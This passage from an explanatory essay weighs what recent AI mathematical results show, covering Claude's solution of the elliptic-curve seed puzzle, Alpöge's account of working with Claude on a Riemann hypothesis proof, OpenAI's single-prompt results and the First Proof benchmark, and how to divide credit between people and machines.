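A reader can check the answer by running the generator from the stated starting point and comparing its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so it has about 10⁴⁸ possible values. Even a search that tried 10¹⁸ starting points would match a given seed by luck less than once in 10³⁰ such searches. It is also implausible that the machine recalled the answer, because the explanation in circulation was different. An agency employee had remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and human searchers had been looking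 for it.

Valsorda and others supplied and publicized the puzzle, but Claude solved it. The solution refutes the claim that AI can find only already published answers. It also makes a deliberate weakness in the curves much less plausible. It does not show that Claude can break the curves, and we can't infer from one solved puzzle how many others Claude would fail to solve.

### Dividing the credit

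Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it does not record who thought of each step. That information is hardly needed to refute the claim that "no proof of the Riemann hypothesis will ever come from work with a machine", but it is very important for refuting "machines cannot prove major theorems without an expert to guide them".

According to Huxiu, Alpöge says he set the direction and Claude proposed the key construction, a long chain of what number theorists call theta lifts. He had noticed how two ideas combined in a much simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. He says that near the end Claude was far ahead of him, in a part of mathematics he had not mastered.

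This account should be treated with some care because Alpöge works for Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading the day before he released the proof, and a story about Claude's brilliance was good for the company. He has denied any commercial motive, and his account is more believable because it gives Claude credit that he could have kept for the most famous proof in mathematics. Readers have to take his word only for how he and Claude divided the work, since the proof can be checked on its own.

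If his account is even roughly right, the Riemann proof refutes the claim that AI cannot make an essential contribution to a major theorem. It does not refute the claim that AI needs an expert's guidance to prove one. OpenAI's October results are more relevant to that claim. According to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres cites, Alpöge worked repeatedly with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. For those results, the main human contribution after training was choosing the question.

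First Proof offers the best evidence of what machines can do unaided, because the organisers ran the systems themselves and published the logs. But its problems were far smaller than the Riemann hypothesis. For now, it is less clear how to divide the credit between people and machines for the most impressive results.

A model that produces a proof from a single prompt depends on the human mathematics it learned from, as every mathematician does. The Riemann proof draws on much of the number theory of the last fifty years, as a human proof would have had to. If a sceptic counts learning from other people's theorems as help, then nobody has ever proved a major theorem unaided, and the claim no longer distinguishes machines from people.

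The human contribution is easier to see in deciding what is worth proving. On the way to the exponent of 9/4, OpenAI's model proved that a certain kind of circuit for testing whether a list contains duplicates must grow faster than the list. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that this answered a question from the 1970s, that nobody had asked the model for it, and that OpenAI had not noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good questions and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether a machine can do it.
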